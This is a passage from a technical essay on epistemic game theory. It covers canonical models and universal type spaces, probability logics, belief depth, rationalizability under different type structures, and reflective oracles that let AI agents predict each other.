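4. Find each type's distribution from its sentences. Its probability for φ is the upper limit of the values of θ for which it contains "the agent gives φ a probability of at least θ".

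The result depends on which values of θ the language allows. Consider a frame with four worlds:

| World | Weather | Ann's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Rain | 0.8 on w1, 0.2 on w2 |
| w2 | Dry | 0.8 on w1, 0.2 on w2 |
| w3 | Rain | 0.6 on w3, 0.4 on w4 |
| w4 | Dry | 0.6 on w3, 0.4 on w4 |

If θ can only be 1, the language can express only what Ann is certain of. She is uncertain about rain in all four worlds, so the language merges w1 with w3 and w2 with w4. Ann then has a single type, which fits any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1, so step 4 does not give it a definite distribution. If θ can be any fraction between 0 and 1, the sentence "Ann gives rain a probability of at least 0.7" separates w1 from w3. Ann now has two types, one for each distribution in the table. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that every type gets exactly one distribution if the permitted values of θ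 come arbitrarily close to every number from 0 to 1.

The translation can also add combinations that the frame does not contain. Suppose a frame has only two worlds, one where it rains and Ann is certain that it rains, and one where it is dry and Ann is certain that it is dry. Ann is never wrong in this frame, but the translation recombines facts and beliefs freely, so it produces four combinations, including one where it rains and Ann is certain that it is dry. Such combinations are always satisfiable, because we can add a new world with the required weather, give each agent there the beliefs they have in some old world, and have everyone assign the new world probability 0.

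Bjorndahl and Halpern then take the possible states of the world as the basic facts and build a probability model whose worlds are all the maximal satisfiable sets of sentences. They prove that this model translates into the universal type space, provided that the events about the world are those we can build from single states. Canonical models and universal type spaces are therefore "essentially the same construct", and each language suggests its own version of it.

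They leave open whether the translation extends to knowledge. One obstacle is that facts and beliefs can be combined freely, but facts and knowledge cannot, since knowledge has to be true. For example, we cannot combine rain with a type of Ann that knows it is dry.

### Finite and infinite probability logics

Bjorndahl and Halpern use Aviad Heifetz and Philippe Mongin's language for reasoning about probabilities in type spaces. Heifetz and Mongin's axioms from 2001 are enough to prove every sentence of the language that is true in all type spaces. An earlier logic by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo also covers statements about weighted sums of probabilities, such as "twice Ann's probability for rain plus three times her probability for wind is at least 1.5".

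These axioms still do not rule out every contradictory infinite set of sentences. Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of at least 0.4, at least 0.49, at least 0.499 and so on, but not at least 0.5. These sentences cannot all be true, although any finite number of them can be. A logic is *compact* if this never happens, so finitary probability logic is not compact. As with common knowledge, the standard canonical model would contain states whose sentences cannot all be true. Bjorndahl and Halpern avoid this by requiring each state's set of sentences to be satisfiable.

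Meier (2012) instead changed the logic to allow infinitely long sentences and inference rules with infinitely many premises. Such a rule can derive "at least 0.5" from the infinite list above, and every consistent set of sentences in this system is satisfiable. A canonical model can therefore be built from consistent sets, and it is the universal type space.

Bjorndahl and Halpern point out that Meier's language, though much richer than the finite one, produces the same universal model. Each maximal satisfiable set of finite sentences extends in exactly one way to the infinite sentences, so the infinite sentences don't distinguish any further types. This is because ordinary probabilities have a continuity property that knowledge lacks. If Ann has probabilities for how long the rain will last, finite sentences also determine her probability that it never stops. But if she only considers things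 possible or rules them out, x and x′ remain different.

### Fixing the depth of reasoning

The length of the sentences therefore matters for knowledge and other beliefs without probabilities. Fukuda (2024) proved in *The existence of universal qualitative belief spaces* that a universal model exists for such beliefs once we specify how deeply the agents can reason.

The depth of agents' reasoning depends on which sets of states count as events, meaning sets that agents can have beliefs about. In *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model* (Fukuda, 2024), each agent has an operator that turns an event E into the event that the agent believes E. Other agents can have beliefs about this new event, which gives beliefs of every finite order. Going beyond finite orders requires infinite combinations of events. For example, *everyone believes p, everyone believes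 that everyone believes p, and so on* combines infinitely many events, and Bob can have a belief about the combination only if it is an event too. *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets (Extended Abstract)* (2019) draws the same distinction, with agents reasoning to finite depth if only finite combinations of events have to be events, and to countable depth if countable combinations do too.

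Fukuda's theorem requires us to fix several things in advance:

- the agents and the basic facts;
- the logical properties of belief, such as the condition that whatever an agent knows is true;
- an infinite regular cardinal κ, which limits the size of combinations. The negation of an event must be an event, and so must any combination of fewer than κ events.

A map between models must preserve the basic facts and the agents' beliefs about every event in the target model. For each choice of these conditions, there is one model into which every other model maps in exactly one way. The theorem also covers several kinds of probability, including those that are only finitely additive.

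The following construction, which resembles Heifetz and Samet's for probabilities, shows why such a model exists.

1. Form every statement that we can build from the basic facts with "not", "believes", and "and" applied to fewer than κ statements at a time.
2. Describe each state of each model by the statements that are true there, and use these descriptions as the states of the new model.
3. For each statement φ, let [φ] be the set of descriptions that contain φ. These sets are the events of the new model. Any combination of fewer than κ of them is also an event, because we can join their statements with "and".
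4. At each description, let Ann believe [φ] if the description contains "Ann believes φ".

Step 4 requires that statements giving the same event also give the same beliefs, and they do. If [φ] and [ψ] are the same set, then φ and ψ are true at exactly the same states of every model, so Ann always believes both or neither. Sending each state to its description therefore preserves everyone's beliefs, and no other map does.

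The construction uses no special property of belief, so it works for knowledge too. It avoids the conflict with Cantor's theorem because most sets of descriptions are not events, and Ann needs beliefs only about events.

Heifetz and Samet's story of the drunken players shows what κ controls. Two of Ann's states can match at every finite position but differ at position ω, where she knows in only one of them whether Bob's final decline began at an even or odd position. The statement "Bob's decline began at an odd position" combines infinitely many statements about finite positions. If κ is the smallest infinite cardinal, this combination need not be an event, and the universal model merges Ann's two states. If κ is the next cardinal, the combination is an event, and the model separates them. That model still merges states that first differ at the first uncountable position, and separating those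 states requires a larger κ.

*The Hierarchical construction of a universal qualitative belief space* (Fukuda, 2025) instead builds the universal model from belief hierarchies. Each hierarchy starts with beliefs about the basic facts and continues past all the finite orders, up to a level that κ fixes in advance. Fukuda proves that every coherent hierarchy of this kind occurs in some model. This can fail for hierarchies that include only finite orders, as Heifetz and Samet show with an example of coherent probabilities that belong to no type. Fukuda's hierarchies specify the agents' beliefs at infinite orders separately.

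### Beliefs outside the language

A critic could reply that fixing the language only hides the excluded beliefs. States x and x′ still differ in what Ann considers possible, even if the language cannot express the difference. Roy and Pacuit concede part of this point, noting that some models agree with the canonical model on every sentence but make fewer assumptions in an absolute sense.

The same reply applies to Fukuda's theorem, although the theorem restricts what the agents can have beliefs about as well as what the analyst can say. If every set of states in a model is an event, the model meets the condition on events for any κ. Even Heifetz and Samet's most complicated knowledge spaces therefore map into Fukuda's universal model, but the map merges states that differ only beyond the chosen depth. Meier's universal spaces for finitely additive beliefs have the same limitation.

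The reply fails for ordinary probabilities, because finite sentences already determine everything that longer ones could add. For knowledge, the reply is right that the models leave out real differences, but how much this matters depends on what the agents can think about and what they have to decide. For example, if Ann cannot form the thought that the rain will never stop, a model without that thought represents her correctly.

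The thought may affect her choice if she can form it. Suppose she is sheltering at a station and can walk home in the rain or wait until it stops. In x she is certain the wait will end, but in x′ she considers it possible that it never will. A finite language cannot express this difference, so it is too coarse for her decision. But if the station closes on day 10 and she has to leave by then, only the weather up to that day matters, so finite sentences are enough.

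Roy and Pacuit suggest that limits on computation favour coarser languages and comparisons of behaviour favour finer ones, but they do not choose between the two approaches. Fukuda's 2024 theorem lets us adapt the depth of the model, meaning the orders of belief it includes, to the game. For any game in which the players only rank the outcomes, he obtains a universal model where common belief in rationality leads to exactly the actions that survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if it is always worse than some alternative. In games with infinitely many actions, the elimination can continue past every finite round, so a model limited to finite orders of belief may be too shallow.

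## How does the choice of model change predictions of what agents will do?

A model that leaves out a belief can also leave out the actions an agent would take because of it. Game theorists often predict behaviour by assuming that the players are rational, that each believes the other is rational, and so on. Players in a model can hold only the beliefs it contains, so two models of the same game may give different predictions.

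### Rationality and repeated deletion

Suppose Ann and Bob choose strategies at the same time and know all the payoffs, so each is unsure only of the other's strategy and beliefs. A type of Ann is a probability distribution over Bob's strategies and types. Ann is *rational* if no other strategy would give her a higher expected payoff under her type's beliefs. She *believes* a statement if she gives it probability 1. There is *common belief in rationality* if each player believes that the other is rational, believes that the other believes this, and so on without end.

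We can delete every strictly dominated strategy (the better alternative may be a random mixture), then delete any that are strictly dominated in the smaller game, and continue until there are none left. Friedenberg and Keisler illustrate this with the following game, where Ann chooses the row and her payoff comes first:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
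| D | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

R is always worse for Bob than L, so we delete R. D is useful to Ann only against R, so it is now worse than U, and we delete it too. This leaves U and M for Ann, and L and C for Bob.

Consider a type space with one type for each player. Ann is certain that Bob plays L, and Bob is certain that Ann plays U. The only rational choices are U and L, and there is common belief in rationality if the players make them. This model therefore predicts U and L, and excludes M and C, which would give both players more. A richer type space restores the missing strategies:

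| Type | What it is certain of | Rational strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, a1 | Bob is b1 and plays L | U |
| Ann, a2 | Bob is b2 and plays C | M |
| Ann, a3 | Bob plays R (b1 and b2 are equally likely) | D |
| Bob, b1 | Ann is a1 and plays U | L |
| Bob, b2 | Ann is a2 and plays M | C |

Type a3 expects Bob to play a strategy that is never rational, so it does not believe he is rational. The other four types are compatible with common belief in rationality, and their rational strategies are exactly the ones that survive deletion.

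Brandenburger and Dekel proved in 1987 that if players are rational and commonly believe that they all are, they play only strategies that survive iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. They also proved that every finite game has a type space in which these assumptions allow every surviving strategy. An analyst who makes these assumptions but knows nothing else about the players' beliefs can therefore predict only that each player will choose a surviving strategy.

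Friedenberg and Keisler ask whether the players themselves could arrive at each strategy that survives deletion by reasoning within a single model. Designing the type space around the surviving strategies would justify deletion by assuming its result, so game theorists usually choose a complete type structure, where every possible belief belongs to some type.

### A complete structure without common belief in rationality

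Friedenberg and Keisler showed that some complete type structures have no state that satisfies rationality and common belief in rationality. They construct such a structure for any finite two-player game in which neither player has a strategy that is optimal under every belief. This disproves a claim game theorists often stated, that in any complete type structure, rationality and common belief in rationality permit exactly the strategies that survive deletion. In the structures they construct, players who are rational and believe in rationality up to any finite order *m* can still play exactly the strategies that survive *m* + 1 rounds of deletion.

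Each type in the construction is an infinite sequence of whole numbers. The first number determines the type's optimal strategies, and the second limits how many orders of belief in rationality the type can have. The limit can be as high as we like but is always finite, so no type believes in rationality at every order.

Such a structure can be complete even though Ann has no type that believes that Bob satisfies every order, because no type of Bob does satisfy every order. If Ann gave probability 1 to each order separately, the rules of probability would require her to give probability 1 to the set of Bob's types that satisfy all of them, which is empty. Every probability distribution over Bob's strategies and types therefore gives some finite order a probability below 1, and the construction assigns that distribution to a type of Ann with the corresponding limit. The same reasoning applies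 to Bob's beliefs about Ann, so neither player has a type with common belief in rationality.

The missing hierarchies can be very simple. In the type space with one type for each player, Ann is certain that Bob plays L, certain that he is certain that she plays U, and so on. Friedenberg and Keisler prove that if a type in a finite type space is compatible with rationality and common belief in rationality, then so is any type with the same hierarchy in another structure. Their complete structure therefore has no type with Ann's hierarchy, although for each finite order it has a type that matches hers up to that order.

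The result holds if the sets of types are compact and beliefs vary continuously with types. The set of Ann's types for which U is rational and which believe in rationality up to order *m* shrinks as *m* grows. Under the two conditions, each of these sets is a closed subset of a compact set, so some type belongs to all of them. Neither condition is enough alone. In the construction with sequences of whole numbers, beliefs are continuous but the sets of types are not compact. Relabelling those types with sequences of 0s and 1s makes the sets compact but the beliefs discontinuous.

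Friedenberg and Keisler also give a condition that is easier to interpret. A structure permits all the survivors if it contains every hierarchy that occurs in some finite type space, because every finite game has a finite type space that permits them all. The universal type space meets this condition, but so do some smaller structures.

### What standard set theory leaves open

Every complete type structure contains all beliefs of finite order if its types form Polish spaces, the well-behaved spaces used to construct the universal type space. Friedenberg and Keisler proved that without this condition, the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), if consistent, are not enough to prove that every complete type structure contains even all second-order beliefs.

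For example, suppose Bob thinks that Ann's probability for L is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so he gives probability 0 to each exact value. Now consider a structure with as many types as there are real numbers, in which every set of types counts as an event. A belief can be spread out like Bob's only if the ordinary notion of length can be extended to all subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. If it can't, every probability distribution over the types gives probability 1 to some countable set, and a structure can be complete without containing Bob's belief. ZFC does not prove that the extension exists, so it cannot rule out a complete structure that lacks Bob's belief.

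This gap does not affect predictions for finite games at finite orders, because a complete structure contains every finite-order belief that occurs in a countable type space.

Set theory also matters in games with infinitely many strategies, even if we use the universal type space. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) studies *rationalizable* strategies, which survive when we repeatedly delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the opponent's remaining strategies. In finite games, these are the strategies that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. Infinite games may have no rationalizable strategies. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and a player gets a payoff of 1 for naming the higher number and 0 otherwise. Naming 0 is never a best response. Once we delete 0, naming 1 is never a best response either,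 and so on until every number is gone.

If some strategies survive, each still needs a type that justifies it. Zoble describes this justification as a game between a defender and a challenger. The defender names a belief that makes the strategy a best response. The challenger picks one of the opponent's strategies that this belief allows, the defender must justify that strategy with another belief, and so on. A strategy is rationalizable if and only if the defender can always continue. But to turn the defender's answers into a type, we have to combine them into probability distributions, which requires a sufficiently regular rule for choosing the answers.

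Determinacy axioms state that one player has a winning strategy in various infinite games where players alternate moves, and they imply that suitable rules exist. Zoble uses the Axiom of Real Determinacy to prove that rationalizability is equivalent to rationality and common belief in rationality for all games with bounded payoffs and Polish strategy spaces. At this level of generality, the equivalence implies that every set of real numbers has a well-defined length, which contradicts the axiom of choice, a part of ZFC. Under the Continuum Hypothesis, which ZFC neither proves nor refutes, the equivalence fails even for a game whose best responses meet a standard regularity condition.

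For more familiar games, proving the equivalence does not require additional axioms. Itai Arieli had already proved it for continuous bounded payoffs, and Zoble extends it to some discontinuous ones. The equivalence extends much further if we assume Projective Determinacy, a weaker axiom than Real Determinacy.

### Weak dominance

A cautious player gives every strategy of the other player positive probability. She therefore never chooses a weakly dominated strategy, since some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Larry Samuelson pointed out in 1992 that caution seems to conflict with belief in the other player's caution. If Ann believes that Bob is cautious, she gives his weakly dominated strategies probability 0, but being cautious herself requires her to give them positive probability.

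*Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) resolves this conflict with lexicographic beliefs. Ann has a ranked list of probability distributions, and the lower ones only break ties. She can place Bob's weakly dominated strategies low on the list without ruling them out. A player is rational here if they are cautious and choose optimally. Ann "assumes" a statement if she considers it infinitely more likely than its negation, so "assumes" no longer refers to her strongest belief.

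With strict dominance, a poor type space can only exclude strategies that survive deletion. With weak dominance, it can also permit strategies that deletion removes. The following payoffs fit an example that Brandenburger and colleagues discuss:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

M is always worse for Ann than U, so we delete it. L is then never better for Bob than R and is worse if Ann plays D, so we delete L. D is Ann's best reply to R, so only D and R survive.

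The next model has a single type for each player. Ann ranks L above R, so she plays U. Bob ranks U first, M second and D last. L and R are equally good for him against U, so M breaks the tie and he plays L. Each player assumes the other is rational, because each ranks the other's rational choice first, and the same holds at every higher order. This model therefore predicts U and L, although deletion removes both.

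The prediction changes if we add a type of Ann that ranks R above L, which makes D rational for that type. M is still irrational for every type. To assume that Ann is rational, Bob now has to rank D (played by the new type) above M, so he plays R. If Ann assumes that Bob reasons this way, she plays D.

Brandenburger and colleagues prove that in every complete structure of lexicographic beliefs, rationality and assumption of rationality up to order *m* permit exactly the strategies that survive *m* + 1 rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. But if the structure is also continuous, no state satisfies rationality and common assumption of rationality, unless both players are indifferent between all their own strategies. Each further order of assumption requires Ann to rank a smaller set of Bob's states above all the others. Her belief is a finite ranked list of probability distributions,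 so it doesn't have enough ranks to satisfy every order.

The complete structures that Keisler and Lee use to allow common assumption of rationality are discontinuous. Ann can assume two events at the same rank only if they have the same closure (the event together with its limit points). In a continuous complete structure, the closure of the event she must assume shrinks with every order, so each order needs its own rank. In Keisler and Lee's structures, the closure stops shrinking after finitely many orders, so all the remaining orders can share one rank.

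Keisler and Lee show that common assumption of rationality can become impossible even when types keep the same beliefs and hierarchies. They start with a complete structure that allows it and change only which types count as close to each other, so that beliefs become continuous. The change adds open sets, and to assume an event, Ann must give positive probability, at some rank, to every open part of it. Keisler and Lee describe the change as requiring more caution. Their result is strong evidence against an early interpretation of the negative result, that continuous complete structures contain too many hierarchies.

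### Types with the same hierarchy that act differently

Hierarchies can also fail to determine behaviour when beliefs are ordinary probabilities. *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* (Ely and Pęski, 2006) gives an example, retold here with a coin toss. Ann and Bob don't see how a fair coin has landed. Each chooses *a*, *b* or a safe action *c*. If the coin landed heads, both get 1 if they both chose *a* or both chose *b*. If it landed tails, both get 1 if one chose *a* and the other chose *b*. Otherwise, a player who chose *a* or *b* loses 10. A player who chose *c* always gets 0.

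Suppose first that neither player has any further information. Bob's choice then cannot depend on the coin, so Ann expects to lose at least 4.5 by playing *a* or *b*, whatever she thinks Bob will do. The only rationalizable action is *c*.

Now suppose each player privately sees a card that is equally likely to be red or blue. The two cards match if the coin landed heads and differ if it landed tails. Neither Ann nor Bob can learn anything about the coin from their own card alone. But if both play *a* on red and *b* on blue, they always win. All three actions are now rationalizable.

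The hierarchies of beliefs about the coin are the same in both cases. Each player gives heads a probability of 1/2, is certain that the other does too, and so on. A map that preserves these hierarchies merges the red and blue types, and so removes the connection between the cards and the coin. This does not contradict Friedenberg and Keisler's result about types with the same hierarchy, because their hierarchies start with beliefs about strategies.

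Ely and Pęski replace beliefs about the coin with beliefs about *conditional* beliefs, meaning what Ann would believe about the coin if she learned Bob's type. With the cards, learning Bob's type would make her certain of heads or certain of tails, each with probability 1/2. Without them, she would still give heads probability 1/2. Ely and Pęski prove that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every two-player game if and only if they have the same hierarchy built from these conditional beliefs.

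In *Interim correlated rationalizability*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007) keep the ordinary hierarchies but change what players may expect of each other. Even without cards, Ann may expect Bob to play *a* if the coin landed heads and *b* if it landed tails, which makes *a* a good choice for her. All three actions are then rationalizable with or without the cards. Dekel and colleagues prove that, under this definition, types with the same hierarchy always have the same rationalizable actions.

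The appropriate definition depends on what the type space represents. If it includes everything Bob could observe, Ann has no reason to expect his choice to follow a coin he cannot see. If it is only a partial description, he may have information that the modeller left out. Even weak information can change what Ann should do. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, she can take a certain 0.6 or a gamble that pays 1 if Bob's choice matches the state of the world. Without signals, she wins the gamble with probability 1/2 and should take the 0.6. Signals that leave everyone's hierarchy unchanged can raise this probability to 2/3, which makes the gamble the better choice.

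### Describing types by their best replies

The universal type space keeps every difference between hierarchies that might matter in some game. In *Strategic Type Spaces*, Gossner and Veiel (2026) fix one finite game and keep only the differences that matter there. They describe each type by the set of actions that remain after each round of deletion under Dekel and colleagues' definition. These sequences of sets form the *strategic type space*. Gossner and Veiel prove that this is the unique smallest description that still determines a type's best replies in every round.

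In one example, the state of the world is good or bad, and Ann and Bob each choose *a* or *b*. In the good state, both get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In the bad state, *b* is better whatever the other player does. In the first round, Ann drops *a* if she thinks the bad state is more likely than the good one. In later rounds, she drops it if she gives a probability of more than 1/2 to "the state is bad, or Bob has already dropped *a*". The only fact about her infinite hierarchy that matters is therefore the round in which she drops *a*, if she ever does.

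Suppose Ann is certain that the state is good. She is also certain that Bob is certain it is good, but that he is certain that she is certain it is bad. She thinks Bob expects her to drop *a* in the first round, so she expects him to drop it in the second, and she drops it in the third.

A finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states, can generate all these sequences. In this example, it needs only two states. In the first, both actions remain, and the machine can stay or move to the second, where only *b* remains and it stays forever. Gossner and Veiel prove that such an automaton exists for each player in every finite game. A player's set of remaining actions can only shrink, so it changes a limited number of times. The periods between changes can have any length, but these lengths have only finitely many different effects on what can follow.

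The automaton depends on the payoffs. If the bad state makes *b* best for Ann but *a* best for Bob, Ann can first be left with only *b* in odd rounds and with only *a* in even rounds. The reverse holds for Bob, so the automaton also has to track whether the round is odd or even.

For a fixed game, the set of sequences is only countable, far smaller than the set of hierarchies in the universal type space. But no finite order of belief is enough to describe every type, since Ann may drop *a* in any round. Gossner and Veiel leave open whether a finite description also exists under Ely and Pęski's definition. Under that definition, a list of remaining actions may not record enough about how players expect each other's actions to be correlated.

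## Can an AI agent predict agents that are predicting it?

Suppose a designer describes two AI agents, Ann and Bob, in one belief model and lets each think about the other in first-order logic. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem implies that the designer can state a property that one agent can have but that can never be exactly what the other believes about it. The designer has some control over which agent has this gap in its beliefs. For example, a semi-complete model leaves gaps only in Bob's beliefs about Ann.

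The theorem may not matter much in practice, because limited memory already leaves real agents with gaps, which are statements they cannot assume. An agent with ten bits of memory has at most 1,024 states, so it can assume at most 1,024 statements. If its language can tell apart eleven states of the other agent, there are 2,047 possible statements to assume. More memory can fill many of these gaps, but by the theorem at least one will remain however much memory the agents have. The theorem matters most for idealised agents, and for the hope that a sufficiently capable agent could represent everything about its peers.

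The theorem also excludes only exact beliefs. Suppose Ann learns that a statement about Bob is true, and learns nothing else, but she has no state that assumes the statement. She must then either rule out some of Bob's states without evidence or keep treating some states as possible despite evidence against them. At a big hole, where she cannot even believe the statement, she always makes the second mistake. Neither mistake matters if her best action is the same in all the states concerned. For instance, if she only needs to know whether Bob will honour a contract, many differences between his states are irrelevant.

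Finally, an agent that maximises its expected payoff needs only probabilities, and a complete type structure includes all of them. Even if Bob cannot assume D, the diagonal formula, he can give it probability 1, and events with probability zero don't affect his expected payoff.

This is a good reply about choosing actions, but it doesn't explain how the agents get their probabilities. A type space only lists beliefs, whereas an AI agent has to compute its beliefs and correct them when they are wrong. To predict Bob, Ann may have to predict what he will compute about her.

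### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about how the other agents behave, gives each a positive probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes what they do. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the agent's predictions eventually become accurate, even if the other agents are also learning and keep changing what they do. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition, that the set includes a correct hypothesis, a grain of truth. They proved in 1993 that if every player in an infinitely repeated game meets it, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

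It is hard to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies of agents who don't know which strategy in the set they are facing. The set of all computable strategies doesn't meet this requirement in a simple game called Matching Pennies. In each round, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if their choices match, and Bob wins if they don't.

Suppose Bob gives every computable strategy of Ann's a positive probability, and in each round makes the choice most likely to win that round. If a program could compute his choices, Ann could run it and copy his choice in every round, so she would always win. But her strategy would then be computable, so Bob would learn to predict it and start winning, which contradicts Ann always winning.

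Bob's strategy is therefore not computable. If Ann also considers only computable strategies, she gives his actual strategy probability zero. The same problem affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones higher probability. AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include environments that contain another AIXI.

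Adding the missing strategies one at a time doesn't work, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If we add Bob's strategy to Ann's hypotheses, her beliefs change, and so may her best reply. Her new strategy may be missing from Bob's hypotheses, and adding it there may change his strategy again. We need a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

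Small sets of this kind are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Kalai and Lehrer used for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Each strategy in the set either starts defecting in a fixed round or never defects first, and all of them defect permanently once anyone has defected. If Ann is confident that Bob will first defect in round 10, her best reply may be to defect from round 9, which is also a strategy in the set.

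But this set leaves out almost all of the strategies Bob might use. Ann could instead consider every strategy, but there are uncountably many, so she cannot give each one a positive probability.

### An oracle that can answer at random

If Ann predicts Bob by running his program, and he predicts her by running hers, neither program ever finishes. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a theoretical device, the reflective oracle, that lets agents predict each other without running each other's programs. A question to the oracle names a program T, an input x and a fraction p:

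> Does T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?

T may use random numbers and consult the same oracle. For each T and x, there must be a number q such that the oracle answers "yes" whenever p < q and "no" whenever p > q. If p = q, the oracle may answer at random.

If T always outputs 0 or 1, then q is the probability that it outputs 1. If T may run forever, the oracle can use any q within a range. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, q can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

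A program can be designed to contradict the oracle. It asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if "no". (A standard theorem of computability theory lets a program refer to its own code.) This program always stops, so q is the probability that it outputs 1.

- If q is greater than 1/2, the oracle answers "yes". The program then always outputs 0, so q is 0, which is a contradiction.
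- If q is less than 1/2, the oracle answers "no". The program then always outputs 1, so q is 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer "yes" to this question with probability 0.5. If the program instead queries the oracle about a probability of 0.7, the same reasoning shows that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.3.

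The proof that belief models are incomplete relies on the fact that no truth value equals its own negation. Probabilities remove this obstacle, because exchanging "yes" and "no" turns a probability r into 1 − r, which equals r when r = 1/2.

Programs also must not be able to find q exactly. A program can narrow q down to an arbitrarily small interval by querying different values of p. But if it could always determine whether its own q was at least 1/2, it could output 0 if so and 1 if not, which would bring back the contradiction.

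### Why a reflective oracle exists

The contradictory program shows how the existence proof works. Suppose we guess a value for q and let the oracle answer according to this guess:

| Guess for q | Oracle's answer | Resulting probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | "No" | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | "Yes" with any probability | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | "Yes" | 0 |

The only guess that can equal its own result is 1/2. On a graph of the table, the middle row is a vertical line that joins the two flat parts, so the graph must cross the diagonal, where the guess and the result are equal. If the oracle could not answer at random, the graph would jump over the diagonal.

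The general proof does this for all programs and questions at once. A guess now contains a value of q for every program at every stage of its computation, and a probability of "yes" for every question. To revise the guess, we apply two rules:

1. The probability of "yes" must be 1 if the guessed q is above p, and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, it can be anything.
2. The new q for a program must follow from the guess for its next step. If the program tosses a coin, we average the values for the two possible continuations. If it consults the oracle, we weight the continuations by the guessed probabilities of "yes" and "no".

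These rules permit at least one revision of every guess, and any mixture of two permitted revisions of the same guess is also permitted. If a sequence of guesses and a sequence of their permitted revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions is a permitted revision of the limit of the guesses. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some guess is a permitted revision of itself, which makes it a reflective oracle. The proof doesn't show how to find this oracle. Game theorists usually use the same kind of theorem to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

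### Agents that learn to play against each other

To choose between two actions, an agent with a reflective oracle has to compare their expected payoffs. It can approximate the payoffs as closely as it likes, but if they are equal, no approximation will ever reveal this. The oracle offers a way around the problem. If V(a) and V(b) are the expected payoffs of actions a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

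½ (1 + V(a) − V(b)).

It then asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and chooses a if the answer is "yes" and b if it is "no". If the payoffs are equal, the answer may be random, but both actions are then equally good. This happens in a single round of Matching Pennies between two agents who know each other's programs. Each chooses heads half the time, which leaves the other indifferent between heads and tails.

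Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies programs can compute with a given reflective oracle solve the grain of truth problem. This set contains every computable strategy and a mixed strategy, ζ, that can represent an agent's uncertainty about all the others. For each strategy in the set, ζ gives every sequence of actions at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. An agent that starts with ζ as its belief about an opponent therefore learns to predict any opponent whose strategy is in the set. The agent's own best reply is also in the set.

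Their first theorem about behaviour concerns repeated games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. If every agent starts with ζ as its belief about each opponent and always plays a best reply to its beliefs, then with probability 1 their play eventually comes within any chosen distance of an approximate Nash equilibrium and stays that close. In repeated Matching Pennies, agents who care little about future rounds come to choose heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise to maximise its expected payoff.

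A second theorem covers agents who don't know the game, or even that there are other agents. Playing best replies to their beliefs is no longer enough, because an agent who wrongly believes that trying something new would be disastrous may never find out that it is safe. The agents instead use Thompson sampling, in which each agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In every computable game, the probability that each agent's strategy is within any given margin of a best reply approaches 1.

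Neither theorem says how long this takes, or guarantees that the agents reach an equilibrium that is good for them.

These results are compatible with earlier impossibility theorems, although they seem to conflict. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for many repeated games, no set of strategies can meet several plausible conditions together. Strategies that use a reflective oracle fail one of these conditions, which is that every randomising strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, also in the set, that always chooses an action the randomising strategy might have chosen. For example, given a list of all programs, a strategy can use the oracle in round t to find what the t-th program would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy chooses an action in at least one round that this strategy would never choose, so it has no deterministic counterpart.

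Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that rational players may fail to learn to predict each other if we change their payoffs by small random amounts. In Matching Pennies, such players randomise only if heads and tails are exactly equally good, and a random change almost never leaves an exact tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to produce exact ties. An agent that only approximates the oracle could not rely on such ties, so it is unclear how much of the result would hold in a practical system.

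### What the oracle costs

No ordinary program can answer every question that a reflective oracle answers. But Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that for each answer, a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right one. The strategies in their second theorem are also limit-computable.

The program searches through larger and larger tables of answers. At stage k, a table covers the first k questions on a fixed list and gives each a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The search has three steps:

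1. Check the table by running the programs named in the questions for k steps, with every possible sequence of random bits.
2. If the table is consistent with the results, extend it to the next question, changing the earlier probabilities by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.
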